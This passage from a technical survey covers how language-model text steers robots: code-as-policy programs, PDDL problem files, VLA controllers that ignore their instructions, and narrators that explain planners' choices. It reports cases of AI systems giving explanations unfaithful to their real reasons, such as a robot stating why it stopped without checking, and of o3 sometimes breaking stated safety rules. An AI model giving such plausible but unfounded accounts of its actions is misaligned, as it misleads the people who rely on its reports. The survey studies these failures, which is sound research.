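Smyth and Suglia's prompt also encouraged the code-writing model to move the agent if something blocked the agent's view of the finished building, but the model often did not do so. The prompt and the code are both text, but a language model can fail to follow a prompt, while the interpreter has to execute the code.

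### Programs for robot arms

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to physical robots a year before Voyager. It used a language model to write short Python programs that combine object detection with movement commands. A comment here has the opposite role from one in Voyager's code, because the user's instruction enters the prompt as a comment and the model continues with code that fulfills it. Changing the comment therefore changes the program.

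Given the instruction to move right until an apple comes into view, the model wrote a loop that keeps the robot moving as long as the detector finds no apple. Once the loop is running, the language model plays no further part in the movement, and the camera input determines when the robot stops. This is a bypass path, but the text created it. If an engineer changes "apple" to "banana" in the loop, the robot will stop for a banana.

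Code can also specify details that a plain-language plan leaves to the executor. A plan to move a can "a bit to the right" works only if the robot already has a skill for doing that. The model's program reads the gripper's position and adds 0.1 to one coordinate. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects. On tasks with several steps, the programs succeeded in 80% of trials and the plain-language plans in 64%. On tasks that required exact positions, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded in 62% of trials, and the plain-language planner could not attempt them. A controller trained on 30,000 demonstrations succeeded in almost no trials of either kind of task.

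The programs can include speech. In one example, the user asks the robot why it stopped, and the model writes a command that makes it say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The interpreter runs this command like any other, so the robot says the sentence whether or not it is true. The command doesn't check the detector or the earlier movement. The model presumably inferred the reason from the previous instruction, which was still in its prompt. The same command would have produced the same sentence if a motor fault had stopped the robot.

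### Writing the problem instead of the plan

A language model can direct a robot without choosing any of its actions. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to translate a request into the planning domain definition language (PDDL), a standard notation that divides a planning problem into two files. In LLM+P, a person writes the domain file, which contains the rules, for example that the robot needs an empty hand to pick something up. GPT-4 writes the problem file, which lists the objects, their starting positions and the goal. A conventional solver called Fast Downward then searches for a plan.

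In a home demonstration, a user asked a robot to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. GPT-4 planned to deliver the bottle and then come back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. The solver found a plan with a travel cost of 22, in which the robot carries the bottle to the side table, puts it down, throws the can into the recycling bin, and picks the bottle up again on the way to the pantry.

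GPT-4's problem file influenced this plan, because different distances or a different goal would have produced different actions. But the solver's search found the step of putting the bottle down halfway, which was not in the file. GPT-4 can then translate the finished plan into English for the user. If the robot executes the solver's version, this translation only describes the plan after the fact, even though GPT-4 also wrote the problem file.

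Liu and colleagues divided the work this way because GPT-4 planned badly. On its own, it solved none of 20 bartending tasks, while LLM+P solved all 20. On 20 block-stacking tasks, GPT-4 solved 6 and LLM+P solved 18. Corrêa's results show that newer models plan far better, but the division still has an advantage because the solver's plan is certain to be correct for the problem as written.

That certainty depends on the problem file. When Liu and colleagues gave the model no example of a correct file in the prompt, LLM+P solved no problems in any of seven domains. Even with the example, it solved none of the floor-painting tasks, because GPT-4's files left out connections between tiles. Most of the system's failures came from errors like this, which often made the problem unsolvable. Errors that leave the problem solvable are worse because they are harder to notice. If the file swapped the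 two destinations, the solver would find an optimal plan for throwing out the mustard and putting the empty can in the pantry.

Faulty files remain a problem. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) tested LLM+P against its own method for household robots and found that small errors in the generated files often made planning fail. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found a related weakness in a simulated kitchen. Some generated plans began by picking something up, although the model had never specified that the robot's hand was empty. Another plan took a pot from a table where nobody had put it. The failures fell into the same categories for all four language models in the study, which suggests that the cause is the way the plans represent the world rather than the models' ability. If so, a better model alone will not solve the problem.

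One remedy, proposed in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), gives the language model more authority by having it examine the rules whenever the solver finds no plan. In one task, the model identified a missing action, starting the microwave. The software added the action, saved the correction for later tasks and ran the solver again. The language model's text therefore helps define what the robot can do as well as what it should achieve. This is useful when the missing action exists, but the solver cannot check whether a robot can perform an added action, so a mistaken correction could produce a valid plan that no robot can carry out.

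### Valid commands that go wrong

Lima and colleagues' robots used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On the mobile arm, o3 could choose among eight actions, including navigating, picking, placing and speaking. The software accepted only commands in a strict format and returned a short message reporting each result. When a user told the second robot, a farm vehicle, to fly to Paris, o3 explained that it could not. The team says that accepting only valid commands kept the robot's behavior safe in such cases.

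A valid command can still be dangerous. An ordinary command to pick up a screwdriver produced the grasp that would have driven the arm into the table. In other runs, o3 ordered the robot to put things down without first checking for free space on the table. These commands had the right format and named real objects, so the software had no basis for rejecting them.

The screwdriver example also shows how instructing a language model differs from commanding an executor. The prompt told o3 that the screwdriver was hard to grasp because of its size, but o3 still chose it over the power drill, on the grounds that it was lighter. The prompt also specified when to check for unexpected events, but o3 checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. Lima and colleagues eventually stated the most important safety rules in several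 places, but o3 still occasionally broke a rule during long tasks.

The prompt did influence the model, sometimes impressively. One rule prohibited the robot from placing anything on a table it had not looked at. The robot could not look at a table while holding a full box, because turning the arm's camera toward the table would have tipped out the contents. When asked to move a full box from table 3 to table 2, o3 sent the robot to look at table 2 before fetching the box. The experiments were demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how often o3 would have planned this far ahead.

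Other recent work concerns how much the text should determine. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that write programs for robot arms. The models succeeded less often as the experimenters took away high-level commands that humans had supplied. The human-written code behind these commands settles most details of the movement, so without them the model's program has to settle more and can get more wrong. CaP-Agent0, an improved agent from the same project, comes close to human reliability on several tasks without additional training.

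In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise a collection of robot tools between tasks. During a task, a general-purpose model picks one tool, sets its parameters and chooses again when the tool finishes. In the *Code as Policies* example, by contrast, the loop determined when the robot stopped. Returning to the model after every tool creates more points where a new command or a user's correction can change what happens next.

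### What a command settles

If the command is the executor's only source of subgoals, the robot has to use it, so edits and vetoes work as they do on the instructed robot. This guarantee is weaker when the executor is a learned network, because it may not follow its input exactly as an interpreter or a solver would.

An executor may do more than a command specifies. *LookPlanGraph* includes rules that repair incomplete plans. If the language model outputs a command to pick up an object inside a closed container, the software adds a step to open the container first. A person who reviews only the language model's output will not see that step. A filter meant to stop the robot from opening a certain cabinet would therefore have to check the repaired plan.

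The command also leaves open how the robot moves. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that generate code, identifies this as the central difficulty in controlling robots with code. Code consists of separate symbols, while physical movement is continuous, partly random and dependent on the robot's build, its calibration and its contact with objects. When o3 orders Lima and colleagues' robot to place an object on table 2, other software generates possible positions, checks which ones the arm can reach and plans the movement. The same command may leave the object in the middle of the table or near the edge.

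The command also doesn't show why the language model issued it. A reason in the log may be correct, but the executor would have carried out the same command with a different reason or none, so the robot's action is not evidence for the reason. In a simulation of the farm vehicle, Lima and colleagues let the battery run low without specifying how far to recharge it. Across repeated runs, o3 chose 80%, 90% or 100%. Its choice set the charging target each time, although nothing in the task favored any of these figures.

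## Text that a learned controller can ignore

An interpreter does nothing without a program, but a neural controller with a camera can act without using its instruction, because the scene often reveals the task, as a puddle next to a sponge may do. Many current robots pass text to a controller of this kind, and the text directs the robot's actions only if the controller has learned to use it.

### How the text reaches the controller

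Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, divided the work between two networks built from the same small vision-language model. The first receives camera images and the user's request, and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user says something. The second, a VLA called π0, receives the command, the images and the robot's joint positions, but not the user's request itself, and outputs the next stretch of movement.

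The first network can also include a reply to the user in its output. Software reads the reply aloud and deletes it before passing the command to π0, so the reply never reaches the controller.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used a single network for both jobs. It writes a subtask *z*, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement *a*. If *o* is the observation (here without the request) and ℓ is the user's request, the model has the form

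π(*a*, *z* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *o*, *z*) · π(*z* | *o*, ℓ).

The request can influence the arm only through the subtask, because it does not appear in the movement term. The observation appears in both terms, so the formula allows the image to determine which object the arm reaches for, regardless of the subtask.

Black and colleagues tested a version of the model that was trained on subtasks but wrote none at run time. It passed the user's request straight to the movement stage. This version performed better than one given subtasks by a human expert, and only the full model did better. Much of the benefit of the subtask text therefore came from training on it. The full model may still follow its subtasks, but its good performance is weak evidence that it does.

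In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, an orchestrating model sends instructions in ordinary language to a VLA, which can add its own reasoning before it moves. Across eight long tasks with the same VLA, the failure rate was 44.5% when the orchestrator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and 22% when it was a model specialized for robotics. Most of the difference came from failures caused by wrong plans and instructions, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. This suggests that the VLA used the instructions, although the orchestrator also decided when each step was over. In a further 9% of cases, the VLA failed to complete its step. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* does not distinguish cases where the VLA picked up the wrong object, which would be a failure to follow the text, from cases where it dropped the right one.

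The 2026 successors have kept this interface. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model that Hansen and Xu describe, can hand movement to any VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text and images as inputs to the company's smaller VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a more capable VLA in November. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, a reasoning model plans from the instructions and camera video, and a separate component generates the movement commands. Humanoid robots with this system assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. A high success rate in repetitive work does not show whether the text mattered, because the same scene recurs with the same task. Physical Intelligence has since followed π0.5 with π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call "steerable" in *π0.7*.

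### Why a connection is not enough

Suppose engineers record a person steering the robot in two kitchens. The first has a puddle on the counter, and the instruction is always "fetch the sponge". The second has wet glasses in a rack, and the instruction is always "fetch the towel". The controller assigns probabilities to possible movements and learns by imitation, with training reducing the average of −log p(*a* | *o*, *z*) over the recorded movements.

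The lowest average that any controller can reach is H(*a* | *o*, *z*), the uncertainty about the movement that remains when the observation and the text are both known. A controller that ignores the text can at best reach H(*a* | *o*). The difference is

H(*a* | *o*) − H(*a* | *o*, *z*) = I(*a*; *z* | *o*).

The *conditional mutual information* is how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the action once the observation is known. It equals the increase in training loss from ignoring the text.

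*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this quantity cannot exceed H(*z* | *o*), the uncertainty about the text once the scene is known. In the two kitchens, the scene determines the instruction, so H(*z* | *o*) = 0. Then p(*a* | *o*, *z*) = p(*a* | *o*), and a controller that ignores the text reaches the same training loss as one that uses it.

If each kitchen came with both instructions equally often, the penalty for ignoring the text would be one bit per choice. If the usual instruction came with 95% of the recordings, the penalty would be at most 0.29 bits. It applies mainly at the start of a movement, because once the arm is halfway to the towel, the camera image shows where it is going and the text is redundant for the rest of the recording. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a related imbalance. One recording can contain thousands of pairs of image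 and movement but usually has a single instruction, and a VLA often receives 10 to 100 times as many pieces of image input as pieces of text.

A controller that follows the text would reach the same loss as one that ignores it, so equal loss does not show that a controller will ignore the text. The two would differ only in situations missing from the training data, such as a puddle combined with "fetch the towel". Lian and colleagues conclude that redundancy prevents a model from learning to depend on the text, but this is too strong, because a network may already connect words with objects from earlier training, and training on the new data does not penalize that connection. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of controller results.

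### Training without the text

Many of these experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in several suites. Lian and colleagues trained one VLA normally and another with the instructions hidden, then compared their success rates:

| LIBERO suite | What the scene reveals | Trained with text | Trained without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Little, since ten tasks share one scene | 97.4% | 9.8% |
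| Spatial | The task, from where the objects are | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | The task, from which objects are present | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long (several steps) | The task, in most cases | 92.0% | 86.0% |

On the Goal suite, the model without text did about as well as guessing among the ten tasks. On the other suites it scored at most eight points below the model with text, and on Object it scored no lower. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, the model without text succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the model with text in 47.8%.

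These scores show that a model could do most of the tasks without the text, but not that a model trained with text ignores it. Another experiment by Lian and colleagues suggests that text did help when the data were more varied. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.13 without text and 0.08 with it. Lian and colleagues call these values comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. In simulated scenes that neither model had trained on, the model without text almost never succeeded, while a model of the same design with text had a 55.2% success rate.

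*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the text after normal training instead. When "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" was replaced with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. When the bottle was removed, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood. These examples are reported without a success rate and come from one task in the Object suite, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. They show that a VLA can ignore its instruction, but not how often this happens.

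### Swapping the instruction

Nonsense does not give the controller anything else to do. A better test replaces the instruction with another task that is possible in the same scene. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, did this with a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT. They ran 21,350 simulated episodes across the Goal, Object and Spatial suites, including episodes with degraded instructions, and later ran 5,400 with π0.5. They kept the starting state fixed and checked the end conditions of every task to see which one the robot had completed. With a complete, readable instruction for a different task, the results were:

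| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: robot completes the instructed task | 97% | 97% |
| Object: robot completes the instructed task | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object: robot completes the scene's usual task | 97–100% | 30% |
| Object: robot completes neither | At most 3% | 42% |

On the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT was sensitive to the instruction's content. It followed a paraphrase as reliably as the original sentence, and it completed the instructed task in 74% of episodes when only the content words were left. With gibberish or no text, it defaulted to a task such as turning on the stove. On the Object suite, it almost always did the usual task, even when the instruction named a different object that was in view.

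The OpenVLA-OFT models in the table had each trained on one suite, but Xie and Alanwar also found the contrast in a single model trained on all the suites. That model followed the swapped instruction in 98% of Goal episodes and 0% of Object episodes, so separate training does not explain the contrast. Because the network and its weights were the same in both suites, whether the text directed the model's actions depended on the scene.

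The different results for π0.5 on the Object suite show that the data alone do not determine the outcome. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to how developers trained the two models. The text had some influence on π0.5, but often not enough for it to complete the instructed task, and in 42% of episodes the conflict kept it from completing either task.

Xie and Alanwar then tried to make a model stop using its text. They trained OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with a colored square in the corner of every image, using a different color for each task. The square made the instruction redundant, so the model could have learned to rely on the square instead. But when the two conflicted, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. When the text was unreadable, the model did the task that matched the square in only 7–8% of episodes.

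Their explanation is that the model could already use instructions before this training. The text fitted the data well, so the model had little to learn from the square. On the Object suite, the model may also have been able to use the layout before training, because the vision part of the network already represented it. The experiment used a light form of training for 15,005 steps, so longer or heavier training might have a different effect.

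Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a similar test on real robots in six scenes. They changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the newly named one in 10.8%. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. On LIBERO's Object suite, all four models in the study went for the original object in at least 86% of trials. Two of the four were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change, but this training did not make them follow the new instruction.

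In that simulated test, π0.5 completed the newly instructed task in 11.5% of trials, well below Xie and Alanwar's 28%. The exact rate seems to depend on details of the training or the test.

Jiang and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activations of π0.5 and GR00T that identified the newly named object almost perfectly. The probes used activations at the positions of the instruction's words, where information about the named object is likely to be present. Their accuracy rules out a complete loss of the name, but does not show that the name reaches the part of the network that computes the movement.

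### Changes that do affect the controller

Models that keep reaching for the wrong object can still react strongly to other changes in the text. On the Object suite, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. Success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T. Replacing only the nouns with random ones reduced success by less than five percentage points in both models. The controllers responded to the text but did not reliably follow its content, since naming another object seldom redirected the movement, even though an unfamiliar sentence disrupted it.

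In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for such effects inside π0.5 and GR00T. They ran each network with an altered instruction, then replaced the activity in one layer with the activity recorded under the correct instruction. If this changed the error in the predicted movement, that layer carried information from the text. They applied this method, and a faster approximation of it, to 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long suite.

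The models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "the left plate" becoming "the right plate". They reacted much less to synonyms and to the names of objects absent from the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, although a synonym leaves the task unchanged and an absent object makes it impossible. A controller that relied on the meaning of the noun should respond to the two very differently.

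The evidence is stronger for GR00T than for π0.5. The correlation between the approximate and exact results was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions the two methods gave π0.5 effects of opposite sign. No robot moved in this study, and Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. Their results therefore show that the text influences the computation, but not that reversing "left" sends the arm to the right.

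Lin and colleagues tested direction words by changing the image instead. They trained a small VLA on short movements, such as raising or lowering an object, and ran 100 cases in each of three image conditions. The model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with a matching image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement. The last figure is below the 50% expected by chance. Wulff and Cangelosi's test shows that direction words have an effect when the image stays the same, but these results show that the image can outweigh them, at least in Lin and colleagues' model.

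Text can also affect the movement indirectly. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the text in the part of π0.5 that computes movements. Success on the Goal suite barely changed, from 96.0% to 96.5%, even though the scenes in that suite do not reveal the task. This is because π0.5 combines the text and the image before it computes the movement, so its image features already contained information from the instruction. When the researchers also blocked this earlier mixing, success fell to 10.5%.

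This finding complicates another measurement by Jiang and colleagues, who used attention to estimate that instruction words supplied 9.7% of the input to π0.5's movements on the real robots. The text's true influence could be larger, because their method would count text information as visual if it had already entered the image features.

Blocking attention can also disturb the network in other ways. On the Long suite, π0.5 succeeded in 71.5% of trials with both routes blocked, 39% with only the direct route blocked, and none with only the earlier mixing blocked. If the missing text were the only problem, blocking both routes should have done at least as much harm as blocking one. OpenVLA, the older model in the study, failed every trial when its movement stage could not access the prompt. The prompt also included fixed wording around the instruction, so these failures do not prove that OpenVLA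 needed the instruction's meaning.

### When a controller follows its text

The results conflict less than they appear to. Models usually follow a new instruction if their training data paired similar scenes with several tasks, as in the Goal suite, but mostly repeat the trained task if each scene came with only one. Even in the single-task case, deleting the text or replacing it with an unrelated sentence can cause failures, because the model has not trained on such input. Measurements inside the network can also detect effects of the text too weak to change which object the robot picks up.

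More varied training data can help a robot follow commands. Black and colleagues placed several objects on a kitchen counter and measured how often the robot selected the one named in the command. This rate rose as they increased the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. They kept the number of distinct training samples the same, so the improvement did not come from a larger dataset. Leaving out captioned images and other web material made the robot worse at following commands about unfamiliar kinds of objects.

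A filter that deletes dangerous commands may not stop a controller that infers its task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the scene's usual task in at least 97% of episodes on the Object suite when the instruction was empty.

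## Text written to describe a choice already made

On the narrated kitchen robot, the planner chooses the sponge and a language model only writes the caption. How accurate such a caption can be depends largely on what the language model receives. The narrator, the component that writes the description, can be one of three kinds:

- A *situation-only narrator* receives the situation and the chosen action, and nothing about how the planner chose.
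- A *record-based narrator* also receives the planner's internal record, such as its search tree, its costs and the options it rejected.
- A *shared-feature narrator* belongs to the same neural network as the planner. It computes its text from internal features that the planner also uses, and writes in parallel with the choice.

### Why not the shorter road?

Suppose a delivery van's planner compares two roads to a hospital. For each road, it adds up the expected minutes and a penalty that the operator set to keep vans away from schools. It then picks the road with the lower total. With invented costs:

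| | River Road (8 km) | Ring Road (11 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time | 11 | 15 |
| Expected wait at the drawbridge | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty for passing a school | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

The planner picks Ring Road, and the driver asks, "Why not the shorter road?" The correct answer is the school penalty, because without it River Road's total would be 13 and the planner would pick it. Removing only the wait at the bridge would bring River Road's total to 17, and the planner would still pick Ring Road.

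A situation-only narrator with a map showing the bridge and the school could answer that River Road crosses a drawbridge where vans often wait. That is true, but it is not why the planner rejected the road. If the narrator mentions the school instead, it is right by luck. Suppose the operator drops the school penalty on a day when the expected wait at the bridge is 8 minutes. River Road's total is 19 again and the planner picks Ring Road again, this time because of the bridge. The map and the choice are unchanged, so the narrator has no basis for changing its answer from "the school", which is now wrong.

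A record-based narrator can work out from the entries that River Road would have won without the school penalty. But if the record contains only the totals, 19 and 15, the narrator has to guess what made River Road's total higher, and would again name the school only by luck. The record may also be incomplete because some planners stop adding to an option's total once that option can no longer win. This one could have stopped after the driving time and the school penalty, which already come to 17. An answer that mentioned the bridge would then cite a figure that the planner never computed.

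For the shared-feature narrator, suppose a neural network scores the roads and a text generator takes the same features as input. A feature that responds to schools may lower River Road's score and also make the word "school" more likely. The answer is then right because the choice and the text have a common cause. But the features also represent the bridge, and the text generator was trained on human explanations, which may often mention bridges. The generator could name the bridge as the reason even if the planner gives it almost no weight. It could also mention a school whenever one is nearby, and then a right answer would again be luck.

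### Rationales for a game agent

Early work on situation-only narrators did not try to give the planner's real reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to explain its moves as a person would, and said that the text need not reflect how the agent decided. Their agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which the player crosses a road full of cars and a river with floating logs.

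Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave the team 225 remarks matched to moves. The team turned these into a grammar, a set of rules for producing similar sentences, and trained a small translation network on the grammar's output. For each move, the network received the move and the state of the game before and after it. Its input therefore included the result of the move, which the agent did not yet have when it chose, but not the values the agent had assigned to its options.

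On three maps, the network produced the right kind of sentence in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common kind. The grammar determined which kind was right, so the score measures how well the text matched what a player might say. The network would have scored the same if the agent had made the same moves for different reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 people three robots that made identical moves. One gave rationales, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one only displayed utility values. People found the rationales most satisfying, and one participant felt able to "get into" the mind of the robot that gave them. They found the utility values least satisfying, although many game agents choose moves by comparing such values, which makes that display the closest of the three to the actual decision.

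A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied how much of the game the network received in order to produce different styles of rationale. It suggested that the natural setting was to give the network the same view of the game that the agent needed to learn to play. Even then, the network works only from the situation, because the agent's view of the game does not show how the agent weighed what it saw.

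### Explanations tied to a driving controller

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguished *introspective explanations*, which draw on the controller's internal state, from *rationalizations*, which justify its behavior afterward. The paper's controller divided each camera image into 240 regions, gave each region an attention weight, and computed the car's acceleration and change of course from the weighted features. A region with no weight could not affect the driving, but a large weight did not guarantee that a region had an effect.

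The team compared three text generators, all of which also received the controller's commands:

- With *strong alignment*, the generator used the controller's own weighted features.
- With *weak alignment*, it computed its own weights, and training penalized it for departing from the controller's.
- The *rationalization* version computed its own weights without a penalty.

In one video, the controller's attention was on the car ahead. The aligned generators produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalization version produced "because it's turning to the right". None of this text could affect the driving, because the team froze the controller before training the generators. Some later driving systems do take commentary as an input.

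Human judges rated explanations for 250 video clips. A majority found the explanation correct in 66.0% of clips with weak alignment, 64.0% with rationalization and 62.4% with strong alignment, which ties the generator most closely to the controller. Weak alignment led rationalization by five clips.

This is weak evidence against introspective explanations, though, because the judges could only rate whether the text fitted the video. The training text had the same limitation, since it came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. If the controller had braked for a shadow and the text had correctly reported this, the judges would probably have marked it wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a true account of the controller's reasons can't be collected in this way.

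Tying the text to the controller also involved a trade-off. When the team forced the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, the explanations scored better on automatic measures, but the controller's average acceleration error rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

More recent work still grades explanations against outside accounts. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared explanations of self-driving cars with an expert's description of each scenario. In one description, a car overtakes another because it has inferred that the other is about to slow down and turn. The accuracy of such a grade depends on how well the expert knows what the planner inferred.

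### Language models that infer a policy's reasons

To measure how often an explanation is right by luck, an experimenter needs agents whose reasons are known. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses hand-programmed agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task. A "Rescue" agent clears rubble and helps victims as soon as it finds them, while a "Search" agent explores every room first. In some situations, both would make the same move.

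GPT-4 had to identify the strategy behind such moves. In one condition, it received examples of the agent's behavior. In another, it received the relevant path through a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that the team had trained to imitate the agent. Each figure comes from 20 explanations:

| Agent's actual strategy | Correct from observed behavior | Correct from the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
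| Rescue | 60% | 90% |
| Search | 0% | 90% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent in a rescue task was rescuing. This guess was often right for Rescue agents but never for Search agents, so a test with only Rescue agents would have made guessing look like moderate skill.

The decision tree reproduces the agent's moves, possibly by different rules, and Zhang and colleagues caution that their explanations may not match the agent's real decision process. In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next move more accurately with explanations based on the tree than with explanations based on observed behavior. But they did not clearly prefer the tree-based explanations, and could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Some preferred an explanation even after noticing that it did not fit the agent's strategy.

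GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer factual errors. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, gave language models a chess position and a move and asked for commentary. They split the commentary into small factual claims and checked these with chess software. Access to similar software while writing, including the chess engine Stockfish, reduced the share of false claims:

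| Model | False claims without chess software | With chess software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% |

These rates measure whether the comments are true of the board, not whether they give the reason for the move. Stockfish's analysis records its own search, and Stockfish did not choose these moves. A commentator may correctly point out that a move wins a bishop when the player only wanted to protect the king and never noticed the bishop.

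A language model is also a poor substitute for such checks. In 264 of the commentaries, at least half the checkable claims were false, yet an earlier evaluation method that uses a language model as the judge rated 39.8% of these commentaries highly relevant.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, checked language models' answers against exact calculations. They chose seven small problems, such as crossing slippery ice or scheduling jobs, for which software can compute the best action in every state. They asked the models which action was best, which of two states was safer, and whether a set of states included a dead end. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and random answers passed 51%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed 43%. Qwen3.5's average ranged from 59% on job scheduling to 99% on the river-crossing puzzle with the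 wolf, the goat and the cabbage. That puzzle is famous, so the model may have remembered the solution.

Gross and Spieker argue that a model must pass such tests before it can explain any policy faithfully. This is true of a situation-only narrator, which has to build its explanation from facts about the environment, but the requirement is too strict for a record-based narrator. If a planner chose an action because it had wrongly rated that action at 0.8, the narrator can report the rating without detecting the mistake.

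Another way to check a narrator's guesses is to test them on the policy itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) splits a draft explanation into separate claims about the policy. For each doubtful claim, an agent runs up to three tests, such as editing the state to see whether the policy acts differently. In the van example, the agent could remove the school from the planner's map. If the planner then switches to River Road, the school influenced its original choice. The final answer gives these test results priority over less reliable evidence.

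### Language models that read the search

Much of the work on record-based narrators concerns Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences of actions. The search records how often it tried each option and how well that option turned out on average. The resulting tree is too large for most people to read.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers users' questions about a planner that assigns vehicles to trip requests. The system sorts each question into one of 26 types and translates it into a logical expression. A program evaluates the expression on the planner's search tree, and a language model writes the answer from the result. On 620 questions, GPT-4o alone scored 42% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the full system with a GPT model scored 72%. Using a record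 of the search therefore helps considerably but does not prevent errors, at least with models from that time.

The question types and logic need expert work for every new planning problem. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3, use the tree's statistics directly. They tested the system on 21 questions about an agent crossing slippery ice. It correctly identified the action the user was asking about in only 15, and 15 of its final answers included all the required evidence. The evidence check covered only whether an answer mentioned the evidence, not whether it drew the right conclusion, and 21 questions is a very small sample.

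When the tree contains too little information about a rejected option, Lu and colleagues' system runs more simulations of that option before answering. This gives the user better information, but the planner did not have the new results when it chose, so an explanation that cites them as the planner's reason is post-hoc. If the new results show that the rejected option was better, the correct answer to "why not?" is that the planner had not simulated it often enough to find out.

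A similar problem can arise when the narrator reads a summary of the record. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a narrative matches the structured report behind it and whether it matches the agent's original trace. A narrative can match the report perfectly and still be wrong about the agent if the report left something out.

### Causal links in a finished plan

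A program can explain an automated planner's plan without using a neural network. The plan lists actions with their preconditions and effects, and the program can connect these through *causal links*. A causal link (*A*, *e*, *B*) means that action *A* makes fact *e* true, action *B* needs *e*, and no action in between undoes it. For example, turning on a coffee machine makes it ready, and pressing the brew button requires it to be ready. A template turns this link into "I am turning on the machine so that I can press the brew button."

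The program cannot add a fact that is missing from the plan, but its explanations can still mislead. In *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, Lindner and Olz describe a robot that has to serve a coke and also keep one in the fridge, which has space for only one. Serving the coke empties the fridge, and the fridge must be empty before the robot can refill it. The template therefore produces the explanation that the robot serves the coke to empty the fridge for refilling. In another example, a robot passes too close to a person and then says sorry. Apologizing has no precondition, so no causal link connects the apology to the passing, and the program cannot explain that the robot apologized because it came too close.

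Their remedy is a counterfactual test. A fact *requires* an action if, had the fact been false at that point, the robot could have skipped the action and still reached its goal. If a coke had still been in the fridge, the robot would not have needed to refill it, so the explanation becomes that serving the coke "requires refilling the fridge." Computing time can grow exponentially with the plan's length, but the whole calculation took 120 milliseconds for a three-step plan on a real robot.

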